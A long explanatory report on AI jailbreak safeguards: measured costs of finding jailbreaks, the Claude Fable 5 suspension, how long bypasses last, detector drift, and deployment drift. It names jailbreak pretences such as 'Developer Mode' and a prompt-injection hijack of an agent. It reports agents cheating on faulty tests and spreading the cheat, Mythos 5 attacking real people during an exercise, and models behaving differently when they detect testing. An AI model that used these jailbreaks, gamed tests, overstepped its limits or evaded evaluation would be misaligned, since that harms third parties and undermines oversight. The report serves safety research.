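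FAR.AI estimated the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues broke public jailbreak techniques down into 67 building blocks, which allow more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 combinations that a computer picked at random and 500 that an experienced red-teamer picked by hand. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in any of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

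| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The price for Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyber requests alone. If one model refuses a person's request, they can try another, so the best safeguards protect the public less than they would if every company had them.

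Experience made a large difference. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model. The counts may be too low, because the automated graders missed nearly a quarter of the successful answers in a check against human judgement.

The two zeros don't rule out working jailbreaks. By the rule of three, after 1,000 random failures the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 working jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The $14,000 is a lower bound for the same reason, and it applies to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools and searches at random. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the result is "not a certificate of safety".

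Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. AISI's work suggests that this is a significant omission. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, but AISI had developed one in six hours. Both results can be right, because OpenAI updated its safeguards between the two tests and AISI also tested longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Still, anyone who saw only FAR.AI's result would have been too confident in the model.

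### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours red-teaming the model before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic thought somebody eventually would.

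Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the US government. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic.

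Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, a blog post named after Anthropic's statement, recorded that requests began to fail at 9:59 that evening.

According to Anthropic, the directive gave no specific details of the government's concern. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could jailbreak the models. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same abilities behind its safeguards. If outsiders had needed only three days to find a small gap, officials could reasonably worry that someone would soon find a larger one.

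Anthropic argued that the bypass was minor. In its tests, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers had bypassed the block only for these probably harmless requests. Anthropic also objected that a general rule of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, since every company's safeguards have such gaps.

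Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its main evidence is a comparison that others can repeat, and it reviewed the report with Amazon and the government. The bypass also did not contradict the testers' statement before release that they knew of no universal jailbreak. However, the comparison does not resolve the government's broader worry, because showing that one bypass was harmless is little evidence that the next one will be.

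Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. On June 26 the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and safeguards, and began working with other companies on a shared scale for jailbreak severity.

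Users had lost the model for nearly three weeks, and the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for the increase but said it would work to reduce these errors. Blocked requests went to the older Opus 4.8, so a programmer with a legitimate task might get a weaker answer instead of none. The 99% figure is for the technique in Amazon's report and doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variants.

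### Whether safeguards are getting stronger

The best safeguards have become harder to break. The time AISI needed to break them rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, and FAR.AI's leaderboard includes two zeros. Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences. Fable 5 is the most impressive case because AISI and others attacked it before launch and, as of June 30, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak.

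OpenAI's figures are consistent with this but harder to interpret. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated attacks against GPT-5.6. The best universal jailbreak from this search at first succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. The repair worked against the attack that prompted it, but AISI was still finding others. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement is more convincing because OpenAI tested Astra with new rounds of attacks from its latest automated attackers as well as with old jailbreaks.

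No safeguard has yet stopped every attacker. AISI's record up to the end of 2025 had no exceptions, testing found universal jailbreaks for both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and Fable 5 had a narrow bypass within days. Davies observes that whenever defenders make progress, attackers develop more sophisticated methods, and expects this to continue. Defenders' progress is also concentrated in a few companies and subjects.

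Both sets of evidence fit the view that safeguards make attacks harder but not impossible. The added difficulty deters people with little skill or patience, gives monitoring more chances to catch the rest, and, as AISI argues, gives society time to prepare before dangerous abilities become cheap and widely available. But a developer who wants a finding to last should state it as an amount of effort, such as "experts found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours", and then ask how soon the public will have spent more time than that.

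In the example of the 10,000 people, suppose the developer makes the jailbreak ten times harder to find, so that it takes 50,000 expert hours on average. The chance that someone finds it in the first month drops from 39% to 5%. The chance over a year is still 45%, and it rises to 95% if better tools make each attacker's hour five times as productive.

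## How long a known bypass keeps working

The harm a bypass can do depends partly on how long it keeps working. A jailbreak that lasts a year can spread through forums to people who could never have found it themselves, while one that the developer blocks the same afternoon may help a handful of people.

People often talk about a jailbreak's half-life, the time it takes some quantity to fall by half, but they use the word loosely for at least four different durations.

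| Duration | Starts when | Ends when | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to the first bypass | A developer releases a system | Somebody gets past its safeguards | Individual cases, and testers' working hours |
| Survival until blocked | Somebody finds a bypass | The developer blocks it | A few repair times |
| Survival into the next model | A jailbreak works on one model | It fails on a successor | Replays of old attacks on a few model families |
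| Loss of accuracy in a detector | A developer trains the detector | It misses more than a stated share of attacks | Ten months of data from 2023 |

Estimating a true half-life for any of the first three would require a large set of jailbreaks with recorded dates and regular attempts to repeat each one, and the evidence so far is much more limited.

### From release to the first bypass

The time to the first bypass depends on what counts as a bypass. Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Europa Press reported in *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) that a security researcher had got past its filters in under 48 hours. Anthropic disagreed. According to Kovacs in SecurityWeek, the company found that some of the researcher's examples had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already available to the public.

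Amazon's narrow bypass had reached the US government by June 12. On June 30, Anthropic still knew of no universal jailbreak. The first bypass of Fable 5 took less than two days, at most three days, or more than three weeks, depending on what counts as a bypass. The longest figure is less impressive than it looks because Anthropic shut the model off on June 12, leaving the public only about three of those 21 days to attack it.

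### From a bypass to its repair

A bypass goes through two stages before the developer blocks it. At first the developer doesn't know about it, and then the developer knows but hasn't yet fixed it. Published cases usually cover only the second stage.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one of the quickest repairs. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. By combining these flaws with a prompt injection attack, CAISI could take control of the computer session the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

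Anthropic took longer to block the Amazon bypass. At least 18 days passed between when the government received the report and the announcement of a classifier that blocked the technique. However, nobody outside a few organisations could use the model for most of that time, so Anthropic had less reason to hurry than a company whose product was open to the public.

Neither case shows how long an attacker could have used the flaw before anyone reported it. The two cases are also weak evidence of typical repair times, since companies are more likely to publicise fast repairs than slow ones.

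Makers of ordinary software also have to get each fix to their users, which adds to the delay. *SoK* (2026), a review of how language models are changing research on software flaws, cites a comparison in which silent automatic updates took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, while manual updates took 41. A hosted AI model has no such delay, because a new classifier applies to every user as soon as the developer switches it on.

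*Do Anything Now* (2023) analysed 1,405 jailbreak prompts and found that one family of them circulated for 208 days. But people may share a prompt long after it has stopped working, and they may keep a family in circulation by rewriting it whenever a company blocks the current version.

### Whether old jailbreaks work on new models

A developer can fix known jailbreaks when it makes a new model, but DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, missed one that had been posted on social media. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for FAR.AI in May 2026. The model refused every harmful request that they made plainly, but a jailbreak written for its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, still worked. The prompt tells the model that it is in an unrestricted test mode for developers.

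FAR.AI used the prompt unchanged and got harmful answers 100% of the time, on subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They estimate that the attack takes about 15 minutes of effort. DeepSeek could still block the prompt on its own service, where FAR.AI ran the test, but not on downloaded copies.

This one jailbreak doesn't show what share of old jailbreaks survive a new release. To measure that, researchers have to replay a whole collection of attacks and count the failures too. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) did this with four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. A program evolved a varied set of attacks against each generation, using strategies such as role-play, false claims of authority and encoded text. Mitra then tried each set on the other three generations.

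Each set of attacks succeeded 12% to 34% of the time on the model generation it had evolved against, but only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. For example, the attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4. Even if every attack that worked on Gemma 4 had also worked on Gemma 3, only about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 still worked on Gemma 4.

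These figures depend heavily on what counts as a successful attack. On Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, close to half of the attacks from other generations got an answer instead of a refusal, but most of the answers were harmless. A small AI model classified which answers were harmful, and a larger model confirmed only 74% of the harmful verdicts that Mitra rechecked.

A new model usually differs from the old one in size, data and safety training, so it is hard to tell which change stopped an attack. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) isolates one possible cause by comparing small models that learned from the same data and received the same safety training, but whose initial training started from different random numbers.

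The prompts that worked best on one model worked about 93% as often on another. But the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other in only 27% of pairs. When the models shared their initial training and differed only in the order of examples in the later stages, the best template matched in 67% of pairs. Retraining a model from scratch therefore seems to leave most strong jailbreaks working, though it usually changes which one works best. If the same holds for larger models, the low survival rate in Gemma is probably due more to changes in data, size or safety training than to chance. But the two experiments used different attacks and definitions of success, so the gap between 7% and 93% exaggerates the effect of those changes.

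Jailbreak techniques can keep working longer than particular prompts. *JailMeter* (2026) reran 11 published jailbreak methods on 12 models from the Llama and GPT families and found that they generally succeeded less often on newer models. But *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks, and 20 of them still succeeded at least half the time on six or more of ten models.

### How fast a detector falls behind

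In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly a jailbreak detector becomes outdated. Their data run from February to December 2023 and contain 3,900 jailbreaks, along with 19,650 harmless queries from WildChat. Most of the jailbreaks come from JailbreakChat, a website where people posted and voted on jailbreaks. On June 9, 2023, the most popular one told ChatGPT to act as though it were in "Developer Mode". Much the same pretence worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost three years later.

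The website's records show votes but not how often people used each jailbreak, so Piet and colleagues simulated usage. For each day they drew ten jailbreaks at random, favouring either the most popular or those gaining votes fastest, and attached a harmful question to each. This produced 3,000 samples from only 76 distinct jailbreaks. They took another 900 or so from online forums and similar sites.

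Researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and ran it unchanged on the following nine months. They set its false positive rate, the share of harmless queries it wrongly flagged, to 0.1%. At that setting, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

Piet and colleagues also tried retraining the detector every week. The current version labelled the week's queries, and they trained the next version on those labels as if they were all correct. This largely prevented the decline.

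| Detector | False positive rate | Jailbreaks missed over the whole period | Jailbreaks missed in the last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 0.1% | 4.2% | 5.5% |
| Trained on the first month only | 1% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, because any detector can catch more attacks by flagging more queries. A service with a million harmless queries a day would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them at the stricter setting in this table and 10,000 at the looser one. The looser setting would have cut the old detector's misses in the last month by more than half.

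Retraining the detector on its own labels gave the same results as retraining it on human labels. Jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the detector still recognised most of each week's new ones and could learn from their variations. But self-training needed enough human labels at the start. When Piet and colleagues began with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught by a detector they never retrained.

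The experiment tested the detector under fairly easy conditions. The data are from 2023, and people wrote the jailbreaks by hand to work in a single message. There were few distinct jailbreaks, so the same ones came up often. Piet and colleagues also assume that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it.

The detector did far worse against unfamiliar kinds of attack. Piet and colleagues tested it on two types of machine-generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data, and it caught only 10% and 14% of the jailbreaks that drew harmful answers. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a similar problem with Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier. Llama Guard blocked 72% of plain harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of requests disguised in three ways that its training had not covered.

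In such cases accuracy drops the day the new technique appears instead of declining gradually, so a half-life can't describe it. Self-training wouldn't help much either, because a detector that mistakes new attacks for harmless queries will label them as harmless and then train on those wrong labels. Piet and colleagues therefore also built a slower monitor that tests whether a suspicious prompt can unlock other harmful requests. It caught 51% of the successful attacks of one unfamiliar type and 79% of those of the other.

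Newer work has not replaced these measurements. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) also studies how classifiers cope with new jailbreaks, but it adds them to a stream of queries at a preselected point and uses no dates, so its results can't show how quickly attacks change in practice.

### Two half-lives from the same detector

The figures from *JailbreaksOverTime* give very different timescales depending on whether we track the share of jailbreaks missed or the share caught. Over nine months, misses grew from 0.2% to 5.5%, while catches fell from 99.8% to 94.5%. If both changed exponentially, misses doubled about every 1.9 months, while catches had a half-life of about 114 months, or nine and a half years.

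The detector would miss half of all jailbreaks after another six months if misses kept doubling at the same pace, but that would take almost nine years if the share caught kept falling with the same half-life.

Neither forecast is reliable. If misses had risen exponentially from 0.2% to 5.5%, they would have averaged about 1.6% over the nine months. The measured average was 4.2%, give or take about two percentage points, so most of the rise probably came early. The growth in misses is usually the more useful figure for a developer, because it shows how much more harm gets through. By the last month, the old detector was letting through about 27 times as many jailbreaks as at the start, although it still caught nearly 95% of them.

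### How long secret software flaws last

Researchers know more about how long secret software flaws last. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, which attackers can exploit until someone tells the maker. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* presents a study by the research organisation RAND of more than 200 zero-days from a private group that looked for them. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, by Herr, Ablon and colleagues, reports that these flaws lasted 6.9 years on average, and that the chance of someone else finding a given flaw was 5.7% per year.

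A quarter of the flaws became public within about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years, according to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017). Almost 40% were still secret when the study ended, according to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, so their full lifespans were unknown. RAND found no characteristic that predicted whether a flaw would last.

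Ablon cautions that the results apply only to similar collections of flaws. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, one dealer instead puts the average life closer to a year, with a range from one month to three years.

A jailbreak of a hosted model probably stops working sooner than a zero-day exploit. An attacker can use a zero-day on a victim's computer without the software's maker seeing anything, whereas every use of a jailbreak passes through the AI company's servers. The company can also change its safeguards for everyone at once, and it regularly replaces the whole model. It has none of these advantages with an open-weight model that people run themselves. Even on a hosted model, the company can spot a jailbreak only if its monitoring flags the request or the answer as harmful.

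### When an attacker gains by waiting

An attacker who has found a secret jailbreak may prefer to save it, because it could be worth much more on a later, more capable model. But it might stop working before then. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a Substack essay, sets out a simple model of this choice.

Let Δ be the number of months the attacker waits. The chance that the jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, so after Δ months it is 2^(−Δ/*h*). Model capability doubles every *τ* months. Using the jailbreak today is worth 1, and each doubling of capability adds another 1, so a jailbreak that still works after Δ months is worth 1 + Δ/*τ*. The expected value of waiting is therefore:

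*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) · (1 + Δ/*τ*)

Each further month of waiting makes a working jailbreak more valuable but less likely to work. At the best moment to use it, the two effects cancel out. The value is then growing at a proportional rate of 1/(*τ* + Δ) a month, and the chance of survival is falling at a proportional rate of (ln 2)/*h*. Setting these equal gives the best delay:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*

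If the answer is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. The essay sets *τ* to 4.3 months, METR's estimate of the time it takes for the length of tasks AI can complete to double. The table shows the results for different half-lives.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 |
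| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13.0 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30.3 months | 42% | 3.4 |

With a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait 13 months, even though the jailbreak is more likely than not to have stopped working by then. The attacker gains by waiting whenever the half-life is longer than *τ* · ln 2, or about three months.

### How well the model's assumptions hold

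In the model, the attacker can use the jailbreak only once. A real attacker might use it quietly today and again next year. Suppose using it now gets it blocked with probability *q*. Using it both times is then worth 1 + (1 − *q*)*U*, where *U* is the expected value of waiting. This is more than *U* whenever *q* is below 1/*U*. For a half-life of 12 months, the attacker should wait only if using the jailbreak now has more than about a 53% chance of getting it blocked. Good monitoring therefore makes waiting more attractive, and an attacker has little reason to wait if the company rarely notices attacks.

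The assumption that value grows by one unit per doubling of capability matters even more. The essay acknowledges that value might grow faster or level off. If value doubled whenever capability did, an attacker whose jailbreak had a half-life above 4.3 months would gain by waiting indefinitely, and one with a shorter half-life would do best to attack immediately. METR's figure also measures task length rather than criminal profit, which may depend more on how well victims defend themselves.

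Many attackers are also impatient. A criminal group needs income, and its members may expect to get caught. If money loses half its value to them for every 12 months they wait, the best delay before using a jailbreak with a 12-month half-life drops from 13 months to 4.4 months, the same as for a patient attacker whose jailbreak has a six-month half-life. Intelligence agencies can wait longer.

A constant half-life fits the software flaws RAND studied fairly well. The essay cites a median life of about five years for them. At a constant rate, a quarter would then last less than 2.1 years and a quarter more than ten, which is close to RAND's figures of 1.5 and 9.5. Jailbreaks probably follow a less even pattern, because old ones are especially likely to fail when a new model comes out, which is also when capability increases.

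If the next model is a year away, the essay's formula implies that a jailbreak that works on it will be worth 3.8 times as much as one used today. Saving a jailbreak for that model therefore makes sense only if it has at least a 26% chance of still working. At most about 7% of Mitra's attacks on Gemma 3 survived, so they were not worth saving. It would have made sense to save the DeepSeek jailbreak, which its author gave away.

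The essay calls it reasonably likely that some well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, as others stockpile zero-days, but offers no direct evidence. Such evidence would be hard to get, because a group that successfully keeps a jailbreak in reserve leaves no trace of it.

### How withheld attacks distort the record

If attackers behave as the model predicts, they use fragile jailbreaks straight away and save durable ones for later. Researchers can only time the jailbreaks they see, so their sample would include too many fragile ones, and they would underestimate how long jailbreaks last.

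For example, suppose that half of all newly discovered jailbreaks have a half-life of two months and the other half have a half-life of 24 months. Attackers use the short-lived ones at once and save the long-lived ones for two and a half years. Researchers who follow the jailbreaks that appear in the first year would find that 12.5% still work after six months, but the figure for all jailbreaks, including the saved ones, would be 48%.

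Companies look for jailbreaks on social media and block them, so a jailbreak that would have worked for months in private may stop working within days of being published. Keeping jailbreaks private also makes safeguards look stronger than they are, because the first bypass can be found long before any bypass becomes public.

A collection of reports on old jailbreaks would make them seem to last longer than they do, because people who find that one still works, as FAR.AI did with DeepSeek, are more likely to write about it than people who try one and fail. Replaying stored attacks can mislead in either direction. For example, a stored attack sometimes fails only because a date in it has passed, and the same technique would succeed with a new date.

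Bug bounties could provide a less biased sample, because they pay people to report jailbreaks they might otherwise have kept secret. A developer could block each reported jailbreak with a dedicated filter, exclude the jailbreak from the training data for later safeguards, and test it against every new version with the filter off. After a year or two, the developer would know how long those jailbreaks would have lasted if nobody had reported them.

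## How use moves away from the conditions that were tested

A safety finding can stop holding even if nobody attacks the system and the developer changes nothing. A test covers a particular mix of requests in particular circumstances, and ordinary use drifts away from both. Input drift is a change in what people ask, for example when a product reaches new countries or professions. Context drift is a change in what surrounds the request, such as the conversation so far, saved notes, today's date or the work of other AI agents.

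### New users, topics and languages

A failure rate is an average over many kinds of request, so it changes when the mix of requests changes. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 0.5% of requests in English and 5% of requests in a second language. If 2% of the test requests are in the second language, the overall rate is 0.59%, and the developer can report a rate below 1%. If the product then becomes popular abroad and the second language's share rises to 20%, the overall rate becomes 1.4%, even though the model answers each request as it did before.

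A developer who has measured each language separately can recalculate the overall rate from usage data, without running another test. That doesn't work for languages or topics that nobody tested. Anthropic's refusal test for Fable 5.1, for example, covers seven languages.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, tested three models in a language and on topics that safety tests often miss. They wrote 60 harmful requests based on crime and politics in Nigeria, such as how to make a Dane gun, a locally crafted firearm. Native speakers wrote versions in Hausa, a West African language. Said and Sani also rephrased the requests, for instance by asking how people did the same thing five years ago. The table shows how often the models answered safely.

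| Model | Present tense, English | Present tense, Hausa | Past tense, English | Past tense, Hausa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 30.0% | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.7% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 40.0% | 48.3% | 15.0% | 21.7% |

For requests in the present tense, GPT-5.1 was half as safe in Hausa as in English. The other two models did slightly better in Hausa, though with 60 requests in each group, those differences could be due to chance. A developer therefore can't assume that every model will be less safe in an untested language, or that those that are will be less safe by the same amount.

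The past tense made more difference than the language. Across both languages and all three models, 40.0% of answers were safe for requests in the present tense and 15.6% for those in the past tense. Someone with an innocent interest in history might well ask a question in the past tense. All the requests in the experiment were deliberately harmful, and an AI judge scored the answers, so the results show how much a model's behaviour can vary with language and phrasing but don't measure how many real conversations in Hausa produce unsafe answers.

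### A date that changes every day

Some of the context changes without anyone changing it. Many open models come with a template that inserts today's date into the system prompt, so the same test sends a slightly different prompt each day. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) examined eleven widely used testing packages and found that none fixed the date by default.

To see whether this matters for safety, they took 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, with the date set to April 26, 2026. When they reran the prompts with that date, the model gave exactly the same answers. They then changed only the date, choosing eight random days between 2024 and 2026. Depending on the day, 15% to 32% of the jailbreaks failed. More than half failed on at least one day, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. Of the jailbreaks that also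 worked on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, 10% to 16% failed on a new date.

Changing the date barely affected refusals of safe requests in most models. Zahran and colleagues gave six models 100 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The four models that don't reason before answering still answered 97% to 100% of the questions they had answered originally. In the two reasoning models, 10% to 14% of outcomes changed when the date changed, but 8% to 9% changed when the date stayed the same and the researchers only processed the requests in a different order.

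The jailbreaks were probably more sensitive because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on one particular date, and some of those must have only just worked.

Suppose someone tries 1,000 jailbreak prompts. Of these, 100 work every day, 700 never work, and 200 are borderline and work on half of all days. On the day of the test, the 100 dependable prompts and 100 of the borderline ones succeed. The tester saves these 200 and discards the rest. On another day, only 150 of the saved prompts work, so a quarter seem to have expired. But 50 of the discarded prompts would now work, so the total is still 200 and the model is as easy to jailbreak as before.

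A new date rarely changed the result for the harmless questions, because nobody had selected them based on their result on one date and most were probably not borderline.

Selection can also make a model look safer than it is. In the example, 800 prompts failed on the day of the test. A developer might list them as attacks that the model resists, but 50 of them would succeed on another day. Zahran and colleagues reran only the successful jailbreaks, so their experiment doesn't show how often a failed one would succeed on a different date.

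The date also affected a safeguard. Zahran and colleagues trained detectors to identify harmful prompts from Llama-3.2-3B's internal activity. The detectors missed 2.4% of harmful prompts on the date used for calibration, and 3.7% to 4.4% on the plausible dates that changed the model's answers most.

All these results come from open models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may be less sensitive to the date. Still, anyone who reruns old jailbreaks to see how long they last should keep the original date, or they may mistake the effect of a new date for a fix. To estimate how a model behaves in use, it makes more sense to test on several dates.

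### Working alongside other agents

Developers often test an agent alone, but many agents now work in teams and read what the others have done. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether cheating spreads in such teams. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code was faulty, so every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade getting around the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its code pass anyway, for example by having it return the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

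Agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could open a record of their teammates' code that marked each entry as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The record contained no hidden instruction to cheat, so prompt injection did not cause the cheating.

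A low rate of cheating among agents tested alone may reveal little about a team. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, there is a 69% chance that at least one of them will. If an automatic check then accepts that cheat and 94% of the agents that see it also cheat, nearly the whole team will be cheating in the next round.

Small details of the setting also mattered. Telling lone agents in one sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted was enough for 30 of 68 to cheat. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 agents in teams with an empty record cheated.

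Rejecting a cheat didn't stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may take a mark of acceptance as permission, and they learn a method that works from the code. The experiments support both. Agents copied the same cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted, but many copied it even when it was marked as rejected.

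Other models responded differently. When it could see one accepted cheat, gpt-4.1 cheated 86% of the time instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A developer would have to test each model in a team to find out how it behaves.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the code of six neighbours, with nothing to mark it as accepted. One agent in each network was set up to cheat. On the first problem, 11% of the other agents cheated in the next round and 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, only 12% cheated after three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

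Vaid's results show that one accepted cheat can change how a whole team of agents behaves, even when every agent's model stays the same. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a faulty test, so the results don't show how often this happens in companies' own systems.

### Long conversations, long tasks and memory

Many safety tests consist of a single request or a short exchange. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer.

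Longer conversations would be riskier even if the safeguards stayed equally strong throughout. If each reply has an independent 0.1% chance of being harmful, a conversation with 200 replies has an 18% chance of containing at least one harmful reply. If the chance per reply rises as the conversation continues, the overall chance will be higher, and a test of short exchanges won't reveal the increase.

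Long tasks add another difficulty because a series of steps can be harmful even if each step looks acceptable. OpenAI paused its internal use of a new long-running model after safety incidents and rebuilt its monitoring to cover whole sequences of actions. It concluded that tests should match the length of real tasks. It also turned the observed failures into new tests and found that improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in use.

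Some products save notes from one conversation and show them to the model in later ones. Unlike learning during use, this changes what the model reads but not the model itself. Vaid's experiments suggest that the form of the memory matters. After working on one problem, agents received a second problem with an empty record. When both problems were part of the same conversation, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Replacing the full conversation with notes therefore removed most of the effect, although Vaid tried this with only one model and one kind of task.

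A note can also fail to restrain a model. The clearest evidence is from July 2026, when AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outsider's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. In its reasoning, it treated the people it was attacking as simulated characters in the exercise.

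Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this incident for AISI with simulated tools. The model can read only a limited amount at once, so during a long task, software periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers edited the summary from just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and that the model was on the real internet. They then let the model carry on for up to 50 turns or asked it questions about its situation.

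With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A safety test that only asked questions would have been badly misleading about how the model behaves in the middle of a long task.

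Five of the other six models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause real harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

Because the runs differed only in the summary, the replays are good evidence about whether the added information changed the model's behaviour. But they all start from one incident, so they can't show how often a model would get into such a situation in ordinary use.

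### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested, the finding may not describe its behaviour in real use, even on the day of release.

To find out whether the incident was a one-off, Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. The newer Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did. Anthropic seems to have largely fixed the problem, but the newer models also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as people intend, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising tests.

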